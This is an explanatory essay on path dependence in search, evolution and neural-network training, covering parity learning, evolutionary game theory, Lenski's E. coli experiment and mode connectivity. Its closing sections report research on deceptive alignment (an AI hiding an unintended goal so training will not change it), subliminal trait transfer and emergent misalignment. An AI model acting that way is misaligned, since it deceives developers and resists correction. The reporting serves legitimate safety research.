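Parity tasks can stall training even when the network could easily represent the answer. The network receives a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of them is odd or even. Changing any bit in the subset reverses the answer, so a prediction based on only some of the subset's bits is no better than guessing.

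A string of 40 bits has 2^40 possible subsets, about a trillion. At any given setting of the parameters, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct subset has a typical relative size of

1 / √(number of possible subsets)

which is about one in a million. The random error in a gradient estimated from B examples shrinks only as 1/√B, so the signal would stand out from the noise only with about a trillion examples per step. (Training that learns from rewards can also slow down when its gradient is weak.)

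If the subset is limited to three bits, only 9,880 subsets are possible. The signal can then be about 1% of the gradient, and roughly 10,000 examples may be enough to detect it. Boaz Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that SGD can train ordinary networks to learn parities of a few bits. The loss stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly, although the network makes steady internal progress throughout.

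When a network learns many such tasks together, their frequency also matters. *Position* (2025) describes a simple model in which networks learn the most frequent skills first. Once calibrated on the first skill alone, the model closely matched how a two-layer ReLU network learned the later ones.

### Telling a stall from a trap

A lack of progress is poor evidence of a local optimum, because a search can look just as stuck on a plateau or a very long path. Researchers can learn more by testing the neighbours of the current solution and letting the search continue.

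| | Local optimum | Plateau | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | All worse | Some equally good | At least one better |
| If the search continues | It stays or returns | The solution changes but the score does not | The score keeps improving |

Kaznatcheev cites a nearly complete test of this kind on a yeast gene 333 letters long. The experimenters estimated the fitness of 981 of its 999 possible single-letter mutants and found none fitter than the original. This makes an unfinished climb unlikely for that gene on its own, though it doesn't rule out a plateau. If some mutants are equally fit, the experimenters would also have to test the single-letter mutants of those, and continue until they had covered the whole connected set of equally fit variants.

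Measurement error makes the test harder, since a small real improvement can look like a tie. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* treats differences within that error as ties, as Westmann and colleagues did for TetR. Its simulated walks step at random between tied genotypes until they reach a clearly better one, so they do not stop on these plateaus as they would on peaks.

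For a neural network, a programmer can check the gradient and curvature instead of a list of neighbours. Downward curvature in any direction rules out a local minimum. A point with no downward curvature may still be a saddle, as in the three-layer example, where the saddle has no curvature at all. If the run leaves sooner when it starts from larger weights, the stall is more likely due to slow escape from the origin. Where noise may be hiding the gradient, the programmer can average the gradient over many more examples. If the average points in a consistent direction, and a small step that way lowers the loss, the run had not reached a local minimum.

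## Stable equilibria when fitness depends on what others do

Testing a solution's neighbours reliably identifies a trap only if the neighbours' scores stay the same as the population changes. These scores often change because fitness can depend on how common each type is, as it does for the warning patterns of distasteful species. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Under these conditions, selection can make everybody worse off. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 units of fitness each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. (This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.) If a share x of the population cooperates, then

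fitness of a cooperator = 3x

fitness of a defector = 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x

average fitness = 1 + 2x

Defectors' fitness is always exactly 1 higher than cooperators', so defectors take over, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1. There is also no global optimum in the earlier sense. The highest possible fitness is 4, but only a lone defector among cooperators has it, and defectors' fitness falls as they multiply.

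### Strategies that resist invasion

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed looking for strategies that can last instead of strategies that are best. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an individual that plays S against one that plays T. S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

While T is rare, nearly every opponent plays S, so the first condition usually determines whether T can spread. The second applies when S and T do equally well against S, and compares how they do in their occasional meetings with T. Neither condition involves average fitness. Defection is an ESS because a defector gets 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is not an ESS because a defector gets 4 against a cooperator, while another cooperator gets only 3.

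The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes what happens when several strategies are common. If xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and fᵢ is its fitness, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − average fitness)

### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag pays 4 if the other hunter does the same and 0 if not, while hunting hare always pays 3. With a share x of stag hunters, stag has a fitness of 4x and hare has 3, so the replicator equation becomes

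rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

Stag hunting spreads only if more than 75% of the population already hunts stag. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable, because a lone stag hunter among hare hunters gets 0 while the hare hunters get 3, and a lone hare hunter among stag hunters gets 3 while the stag hunters get 4. A population can therefore keep hunting hare indefinitely, even though everyone would do better if they all hunted stag.

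This trap captures populations from a wider range of starting shares than the valley in average fitness would suggest. When 70% of individuals hunt stag, average fitness is 2.86. As that share declines, the average falls to 2.44 at 37.5%, then rises to 3 once every individual hunts hare. If selection always increased average fitness, a population at 70% would instead move to all stag, where the average is 4. It does not, because an extra stag hunter also benefits the other stag hunters, and that gain raises the average without making stag the better choice for an individual.

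Selection does climb a surface in this game, though not average fitness. Subtracting the same amount from both payoffs against a given opponent doesn't change which strategy does better. If we subtract 3 from both payoffs against a stag hunter, stag gets 1 there and hare gets 0. The average payoff in this altered game is

x² + 3(1 − x)²

and selection always raises it. It is lowest at x = 0.75, and its two peaks are 1 for all stag and 3 for all hare. Hare is thus the global optimum of the quantity that selection actually increases.

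### Stable strategies that gradual change never reaches

A population may not evolve towards an ESS, even if it starts near one. Researchers in adaptive dynamics study when it does, using continuous traits such as size. They calculate whether a rare mutant with trait value y can spread when everyone else has value x, and then follow the population through a long series of replacements that each change the trait slightly.

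Suppose partners invest in a joint project, and each gets

3 × own investment × partner's investment − (own investment)²

If nobody invests, a mutant loses by investing, so zero investment is an ESS. But if everyone invests 0.1, each gets 0.02, while a mutant who invests 0.15 gets 0.0225. The best investment is always 1.5 times what the others invest, so once the population moves slightly away from zero, selection pushes it further.

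The reverse can also happen. Imagine birds that eat seeds, with medium-sized seeds the most common. Gradual change leads to medium beaks, but then all the birds compete for the same seeds. Let the number of birds that the food can support fall as e^(−d²/8) with a beak's distance d from medium, and let competition between two birds fall as e^(−d²/2) with the difference d between their beaks. A rare mutant at distance 1 has food for 88% as many birds but faces only 61% of the competition, so it spreads. Mutants on both sides can do this, and the population splits in two, which biologists call evolutionary branching. Gradual change has led the population to the least fit trait in its neighbourhood. (In a sexual species, interbreeding may prevent the split unless birds prefer similar mates.)

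If competition extended further than the food supply, medium beaks would be stable as well as reachable. In 1983, Ilan Eshel called this combination continuous stability.

### Which equilibrium rare mutants select

Neither equilibrium of the stag hunt is permanent if individuals sometimes switch strategies at random, through mutation, mistakes or experiment. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a way to determine which one prevails. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mutation rate shrinks to zero. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) explains that, with two equilibria, it is enough to compare how hard each is to leave. The number of simultaneous mutants needed to leave an equilibrium plays the same role as barrier height when noise lets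 a search escape a local optimum on a fixed landscape.

In a population of 100, switching from hare to stag takes about 75 simultaneous mutants, while switching back takes about 25. If each individual mutates with a small probability ε, the chances of these switches are roughly proportional to ε^75 and ε^25. As ε shrinks, the first becomes negligible compared with the second, so hare prevails.

Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that in large populations this process selects the risk-dominant strategy, the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, hare has an average payoff of 3 and stag has an average payoff of 2. If both strategies had the same worst payoff, the population would settle on the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Young (1993), in *The Evolution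 of Conventions*, similarly concluded that individuals who know only part of what others have done and occasionally make mistakes typically play one equilibrium almost all the time. With three strategies, however, a strategy that risk-dominates each of the others may still not be stochastically stable, according to *Stochastic stability in spatial games*.

These results describe the very long run. In the table, each individual picks the better strategy for the group's current shares, except that 5% choose the other one by mistake. (At exactly 75% stag the two strategies pay the same, so some of the counts could be one higher.)

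| Group size | Mistakes to leave stag | Average wait, in periods | Mistakes to leave hare | Average wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 390 | 15 | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 25 | 55 billion | 75 | 5.5 × 10^74 |

With one period per day, a population of 100 that started with stag would keep playing it for about 150 million years, even though hare is the stochastically stable equilibrium. Ellison (1993) therefore concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what large populations do when anyone can meet anyone.

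### Neighbours, imitators and groups

Ellison also found that the long-run forces may matter much sooner if individuals interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose 100 stag hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the person on either side. Anyone with one neighbour of each kind expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so two adjacent hare hunters are enough to convert the people next to them. Hare then spreads by one person in each direction per period and takes over within 49 periods. If hunters make mistakes 5% of the time, some adjacent pair switches to hare by mistake every few periods, so the wait shrinks from 55 billion periods to a few dozen.

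Experiments with people show a similar contrast. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the equilibrium that paid everyone best, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

Changing how individuals choose strategies can reverse the prediction. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, individuals meet in random pairs and copy the strategy with the higher average payoff. If two stag mutants in a hare population happen to meet, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, and the whole population copies them. Two mutants are therefore enough to move the population from hare to stag, but moving a population of 100 from stag to hare takes more than 20, so stag is stochastically stable.

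But *Long-run behavior of games with many players* reports that for any fixed mutation rate, a large enough population in a version of this model still plays the risk-dominant strategy nearly all the time. This is because a lucky pair of stag hunters no longer makes any difference in a large population. With a million hare hunters and a mutation rate of 1%, about 10,000 individuals hunt stag, but only about 1% of them meet another stag hunter, so stag's average payoff is 0.04.

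The prediction also depends on mutations being equally common at both equilibria. If stag hunters switch by mistake 0.1% of the time, hare hunters need to do so only slightly more than 10% of the time for a population of 100 to favor stag in the long run. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that different attitudes to risk can keep a population divided between two strategies even when everyone has the same payoffs and prefers the same outcome.

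Competition between groups can favour stag. Both equilibria resist small numbers of migrants, so neighbouring groups can stay different, and groups of stag hunters have a third more offspring. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1990 that a better equilibrium can spread in this way, much as in the last phase of Wright's shifting balance. But some group has to reach stag first. In the table, a group of five takes about 33,000 periods to reach stag and loses it about 44 periods later, so it would have to spread its strategy quickly. A group of 20 keeps stag for longer but would almost never reach it.

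### Populations that go round in circles

Some games have no equilibrium where the population settles. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If 60% of a population plays rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, paper has a fitness of 0.5, rock has −0.2 and scissors −0.3. Paper spreads until scissors does better, then scissors spreads until rock does better, and so on. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a cycle of this kind in 1996 among male side-blotched lizards, whose three throat colours correspond to three mating strategies.

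Under the replicator equation, the population returns exactly to its starting shares, and its average fitness is zero throughout. No quantity can keep rising around a closed loop, so selection has no surface to climb, unlike in the stag hunt. If a win adds more fitness than a loss removes, the population instead spirals in towards equal shares. If a win adds less than a loss removes, the swings grow until each strategy nearly vanishes in turn.

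Cycles also occur in self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a program may forget how to beat its earlier versions, so an old strategy can become effective again. Training against an even mixture of all past versions prevents this but can waste many games on weak opponents.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Core War, a game in which small programs share a virtual computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and each round of evolution produced a new champion to defeat earlier ones. The researchers counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. They found 77% fewer of these sets when each new program trained against up to ten previous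 champions instead of only the latest. Such sets make cycling possible, but the count does not measure how often evolution returned to an old strategy.

### Language models that learn to be greedy

Self-play can also settle on an equilibrium that is bad for every player. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models against themselves in three games. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to higher reward, and rewarded each player only for its own gains.

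In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two players split ten coins each round. Each coin is usually worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The players exchange messages, then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The players do best if whoever values the coins more takes them all, which gives each an average reward of 50 as the roles alternate. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, and the average is 27.5.

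The models learned to demand all the coins after telling each other the truth about their hands. Some Qwen models did better for a while before they turned to this greedy play, while Llama and Gemma models went straight to it. Greedy play also took over in the other two games, one of which was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed to disguise it from the models.

For comparison, the team trained cooperative models on the sum of both players' rewards. They also trained reciprocating models with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how a player's actions affect the other player. The reciprocating models learned to cooperate with fair partners and punish greedy ones. The table gives the average reward for the model in each row against the model in each column.

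| | Greedy | Cooperative | Reciprocating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocating | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Among these three strategies, greed is evolutionarily stable, because both alternatives get less than 27.5 against a greedy model. Cooperation is narrowly unstable, because a greedy model gets 50.6 against cooperators, while they get 49.9 against each other. Reciprocation is stable against greed, so those two strategies form a stag hunt. By these averages, reciprocating models would spread in a mixed population of the two once they made up about 10% of it. However, results differed widely between runs, and two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play.

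Piche and colleagues also tried training models against their own earlier versions, the same kind of remedy that reduced cycling in Core War. It helped in one game when they combined it with Advantage Alignment, but every run without Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play.

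## Whether repeated runs end in the same place

Two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play, so a researcher who ran it only once could have concluded either that the method succeeds or that it fails. Repeating a search is the most direct way to test whether it has only one endpoint, but a few repeats can miss an uncommon endpoint. If one run in ten ends somewhere different, a set of 12 runs will miss that endpoint 28% of the time.

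Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same place. Two runs may reach equal performance, measured as fitness or loss, and still behave differently in new conditions. Runs that behave alike may have different mutations or parameters. In the DHFR simulations, most walks reached a high peak because the basins overlapped, but walks from the same start ended at about 30 different peaks.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

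In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from two strains that differ by a neutral mutation, which changes the colour of their colonies on a test plate. According to Mauger (2025), *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh glucose medium every day. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the researchers can restart evolution from an earlier point or let evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors.

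The experiment is still running. It moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan State University in September 2025, when it restarted at 82,000 generations. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the team had frozen the samples for generation 82,500 by that November.

The populations changed in similar ways at first. Their cells grew larger, the coiling of their DNA changed, and they began growing soon after each transfer instead of about an hour later. Fitness rose quickly in all of them and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues asked whether it was approaching a ceiling. They fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data, where *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

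with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first curve never rises above 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The second, a power law, passes that level at about 52,000 generations and keeps rising, but so slowly that fitness would take about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers, to reach twice the ancestor's. The power law fitted the data better. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the first curve predicted too little improvement.

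For *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 competitions to measure how much fitness rose between generations 40,000 and 60,000. They tested nine populations, because the standard method no longer worked for the other three. The curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

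These results don't prove that fitness has no limit, since a curve with a much higher ceiling might fit the data as well. They also don't identify the cause of the slowdown. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between competing explanations, including some without epistasis. But the populations' fitness was clearly still rising, so the differences between them are not yet differences between endpoints.

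Those differences were small but lasting. Typical populations differed in fitness by several per cent, and the three with mutation rates about 100 times the normal rate were the fittest. One population, Ara+1, was at least 4% less fit than any other. It gained the least, although it should have had the most room to improve, since helpful mutations in this experiment usually give larger benefits to less fit bacteria. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it is stuck in a region of the landscape with fewer opportunities to improve, possibly because pieces of mobile DNA damaged some of its genes.

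The exact ranking of the populations is less certain. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed Wiser's data and calculated fitness both per generation and per daily cycle. The long-term trend was the same under both measures, but the ranking of the 12 populations differed at almost every time point, as did the population that was fittest overall.

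The populations reached similar fitness mostly through different mutations. Helpful mutations often occurred in the same genes in most populations, but very few changed the same DNA letter in the same way. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (2026) describes this as a common result of long experiments, in which fitness gains slow predictably but the exact mutations and their order are usually unpredictable. Evolution may repeat itself more closely in small genomes. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (2026) found some identical whole genomes in several separate lines of a virus that infects bacteria, although they were never the most common genome in any line.

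An exact match can also arise without selection for it. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Texas, noticed that the colonies of one population were changing colour, a case she described on the project's site. A mutation had exactly reversed the one that distinguished the two founding strains, and within a few hundred generations every colony she grew had the new colour. The reversal has no effect on fitness in the flasks, so it probably spread because the same bacteria carried a helpful mutation.

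### Citrate in one flask

The medium also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria obtain iron. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present, because it can't bring it into the cell. Just before generation 31,500, a variant in one population began to use citrate weakly, according to Zachary Blount's doctoral dissertation. Shortly after generation 33,000, that population grew several-fold, and the flask became visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations has evolved the ability to use citrate this way.

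The mutation that first allowed citrate use duplicated a piece of DNA and switched on a transporter gene that is normally inactive when oxygen is present. This mutation might have been extremely rare but possible in any of the populations at any time. Alternatively, earlier mutations might have made it more likely or more useful. Lenski's team could use frozen samples to test these explanations, because if the first is right, bacteria from every generation should have the same small chance of producing a citrate user.

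Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted evolution from different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from 60 bacteria taken from the first 15,000 generations. Since none of these 17.4 trillion cells evolved citrate use, the rate for these early bacteria is unlikely to be above about one in 6 trillion. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use, so the researchers concluded that at least one enabling mutation had appeared by generation 20,000.

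Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the first mutation on the route to citrate use into bacteria from various stages of the population's history. The mutation was slightly helpful in the ancestor, but many other available mutations were more helpful and would have outcompeted it. As the population improved at using glucose, later mutations made it harmful, and further ones then made it helpful again. By then, adaptation had slowed and competition was weaker.

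Critics doubt that the case demonstrates contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object to how others have interpreted the single success in 12 flasks. In 2016 they and a colleague reported that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use in as few as 12 generations if experimenters select for it directly. This is strong evidence against the idea that *E. coli* can hardly ever acquire the trait. But it is compatible with the replays, because an outcome that is nearly inevitable under direct selection can still depend on history when citrate use must compete with better ways of using glucose, as it did in the experiments by Blount and colleagues.

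### Contingency and convergence

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" and letting it run again to test how much history matters. He predicted a result "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). He called this dependence on earlier events contingency.

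Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argues in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) that the range of workable solutions is narrow, so evolution repeatedly reaches the same ones. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that separated billions of years ago, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Species in both groups also adapted independently to extreme heat and to very salty water. But a list of repeated solutions leaves out the times when evolution could have repeated one and did not, which weakens the argument.

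*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) defines contingency as the sensitivity of outcomes to the details of history. It concludes that closely related lineages often evolve in similar ways, especially in overall performance, and that outcomes are more likely to differ the longer the lineages have been separate. Gould and Conway Morris can both be partly right, because a general solution such as a swimming motor may evolve repeatedly even if no particular species would.

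Epistasis is one source of contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without it, earlier mutations don't affect whether later ones help. Contingency doesn't have to make populations diverge. If one mutation is almost certain to occur early and a second helps only when the first is present, all the populations may acquire both. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports both strong parallelism and frequent contingency in the same experiment.

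In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to measure the effects of adaptation, chance and history separately. They took a genotype from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations, split each into three copies and let all 36 evolve on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The average change measured adaptation. Differences between copies of one genotype measured chance, and differences between the 12 starting genotypes measured history.

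The 12 genotypes initially varied widely in fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended with similar fitness. History and chance had a stronger influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. Selection can thus remove the effects of history from a trait it acts on while leaving them in other traits. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* similarly found that history affected viruses' genes but not their observable traits.

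The source of variation also affects repeatability. Lenski's populations began without genetic variation apart from the colour marker, so each relied on its own new mutations. In *Beyond Fixation* (2026), replicate populations that started with plenty of variation reached very similar genetic states after researchers reversed the direction of selection. Every replicate began with the same helpful alleles, so the outcome depended much less on which mutation arose first.

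A population with a long history can also use up the helpful mutations that it usually produces. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes experiments with *E. coli* engineered to produce different kinds of mutation. Strains that produced more of the normally rare kinds had access to a larger number of helpful mutations, while strains that produced even more of the common kinds had up to ten times fewer.

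### Joining two trained networks

Programmers repeat a neural network's training with a different random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Runs with different seeds almost never end with the same parameters, but some of the difference is only in how the network's units are numbered.

Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons has to output the size of its input without the sign:

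output = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

Weights of 1 and −1 do this perfectly, and so do −1 and 1. These are the same network with its neurons in a different order. Halfway along the straight line between them, however, both weights are zero and so is every output. No other path helps, because these are the only two perfect solutions. With a third neuron, a perfect path exists:

(1, −1, 0) → (0, −1, 1) → (−1, 0, 1) → (−1, 1, 0)

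Along each straight segment, the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative weights to −1, so the network makes no errors anywhere on the path. The extra neuron makes it possible to avoid the barrier.

In 2018 two teams, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, independently found that low-loss paths can also join large networks trained from different seeds. Garipov's team kept two trained networks fixed, joined them by a path with a bend, and adjusted the bend to minimise the average loss along the path. The loss stayed low all the way, although it rose sharply on the straight line between the same two networks. Researchers call the existence of such low-loss paths mode connectivity.

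Random differences between two runs seem to matter most early in training. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in its training, then trained the copies on the same examples in different orders. When they copied a network at the very start, a barrier usually separated the results. For a small image classifier, copying after about 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier.

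Relabelling neurons can remove barriers between runs that share no training. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 9 × 10^157 ways, and the network computes the same function in every order if the connections move with the neurons. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues suggested that independently trained networks would usually have almost no barrier between them once one network's neurons were put in the right order. The next year, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for matching the neurons and joined two wide image classifiers by a straight low-loss line. The barrier remained in narrower networks, so relabelling does not explain every difference between runs.

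These results make it less likely that ordinary training runs end in isolated valleys, at least in wide networks, but they do not show that the runs learn the same thing. As with flat minima, the shape of the training loss alone does not determine how a network behaves on new data.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

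The team then used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that mainly checks for shared words will answer that it does. The copies' accuracy on pairs like these ranged from 0% to 66%. Few training examples made this shortcut give a wrong answer, so chance had a large influence on how much each copy relied on it.

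Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in several practical systems later that year. Some of their networks were trained to detect signs of disease in photographs of the eye. Networks that differed only in seed had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They called the problem underspecification, because the training data and test score left several solutions equally acceptable.

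These differences can coincide with barriers in the loss. In 2022 Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues examined language models that had learned tasks like McCoy's and found that the models formed groups. Loss stayed low along a straight line between two models in the same group, but a line between groups crossed a barrier. The groups also generalised differently, with one relying more on shared words and another on sentence structure. This difference barely showed in their loss on the usual test data.

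### Whether representations converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or learn from different data, such as text and images. If this is right, differences between seeds might matter less.

The hypothesis concerns representations, the lists of numbers that a network produces internally for each input. Two models may use different numbers but agree about which inputs are similar. Suppose researchers give 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they list the ten others that each model treats as most similar, then count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their lists by chance. Using this kind of comparison,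 Huh's team found that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models. However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, where identical lists would score 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise simply because models are wider or deeper. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so if researchers report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, two 12-layer models have 144 chances to match, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

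To correct for this, the team shuffled one model's inputs so that its representations no longer corresponded to the other model's, then measured how much similarity arose by chance. After this correction, most of the increase in similarity with model size disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. The models still matched on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

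*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. The result therefore doesn't establish that similarity is only local. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the broader concern that some of the apparent agreement may be coincidental, because larger models have more internal activity that can correlate with something by chance.

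The correction is also in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss of global similarity can result from applying the correction to the best score across all layers. It concludes that whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question. Both sides accept that larger models agree more on nearest neighbours.

Even if models converge strongly on the same representations, they may not behave the same way. McCoy's 100 models started from identical pretrained parameters, so their representations were probably very similar, but the models differed greatly in how they used those representations.

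### What path dependence means for learned goals

Some researchers worry that a future AI system could learn a goal its developers did not intend and hide it. The system would behave well during training because it understood that training would otherwise change it. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a system and one with the intended goal could have the same training loss, so the loss alone could not determine which one training produces.

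In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considered both high and low path dependence. If path dependence is low, nearly every run ends with the same kind of solution, perhaps the simplest, and the important question is which kind training favours overall. Hubinger argued that a bias towards simplicity could favour deception, because a great many goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training.

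If path dependence is high, the order in which a system learns things matters. It might acquire the intended goal first and keep it, or it might acquire a different goal and then learn enough about training to hide it. Training would then put little pressure on the system to change that goal. Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment was likely whether path dependence was high or low. Critics can dispute whether a system would form a stable goal so early, or whether hiding a goal would be as easy to learn as doing the task.

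If training is highly path dependent, developers could try to influence its early stages, and a good result in one run would be weak evidence about the next. If path dependence is low, changing the random seed would have little effect on the result, so developers would have to change the data, the objective or the network's design.

Recent evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Full training runs of the largest models cost too much to repeat dozens of times, so researchers have studied smaller models and fine-tuning. In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of up to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from a few outliers, the models learned in very similar ways. This suggests that general language ability has low path dependence, but the study did not measure goals.

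In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where what a model learned from the same data depended heavily on its starting parameters. They instructed a language model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, from which they removed any obvious references. A second model trained on these lists then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect generally disappeared if the two models had different starting parameters.

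Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that separate runs converge. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later trained several copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice and found that similar internal changes accounted for much of the harmful behaviour. Removing the pattern identified in one copy from other copies made them misbehave much less. But all the copies began from the same model, which may be why they changed in similar ways. The harmful behaviour was also easy to observe, whereas Hubinger's argument concerns goals that make no difference to behaviour during training.

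## Training and program search that stall before the target

Copies of one model may change in similar ways during fine-tuning partly because they start with the same tendencies. Those tendencies matter even more in reinforcement learning, where a model usually learns only from its own outputs. If it hardly ever produces the best output, training may take a very long time to make that output common, even if there is no local optimum where training could get stuck.

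### A better action that the learner rarely tries

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. It keeps a score for each, θ₁ and θ₂, and picks the better action with probability

p = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

This formula is the softmax, which language models also use to pick each token (a word or part of a word). The average reward is p. Policy gradient methods change each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, which is p(1 − p) for θ₁ and −p(1 − p) for θ₂. The difference between the scores therefore grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). A small increase in that difference raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

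rate of change of p = 2p²(1 − p)²

Integrating gives the time it takes to go from p to 50%:

½ × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]

Under natural selection with the same payoffs, the replicator equation gives a rate of only p(1 − p), and the time to reach 50% is ln((1 − p)/p).

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to 50%, policy gradient | Time to 50%, selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
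| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |

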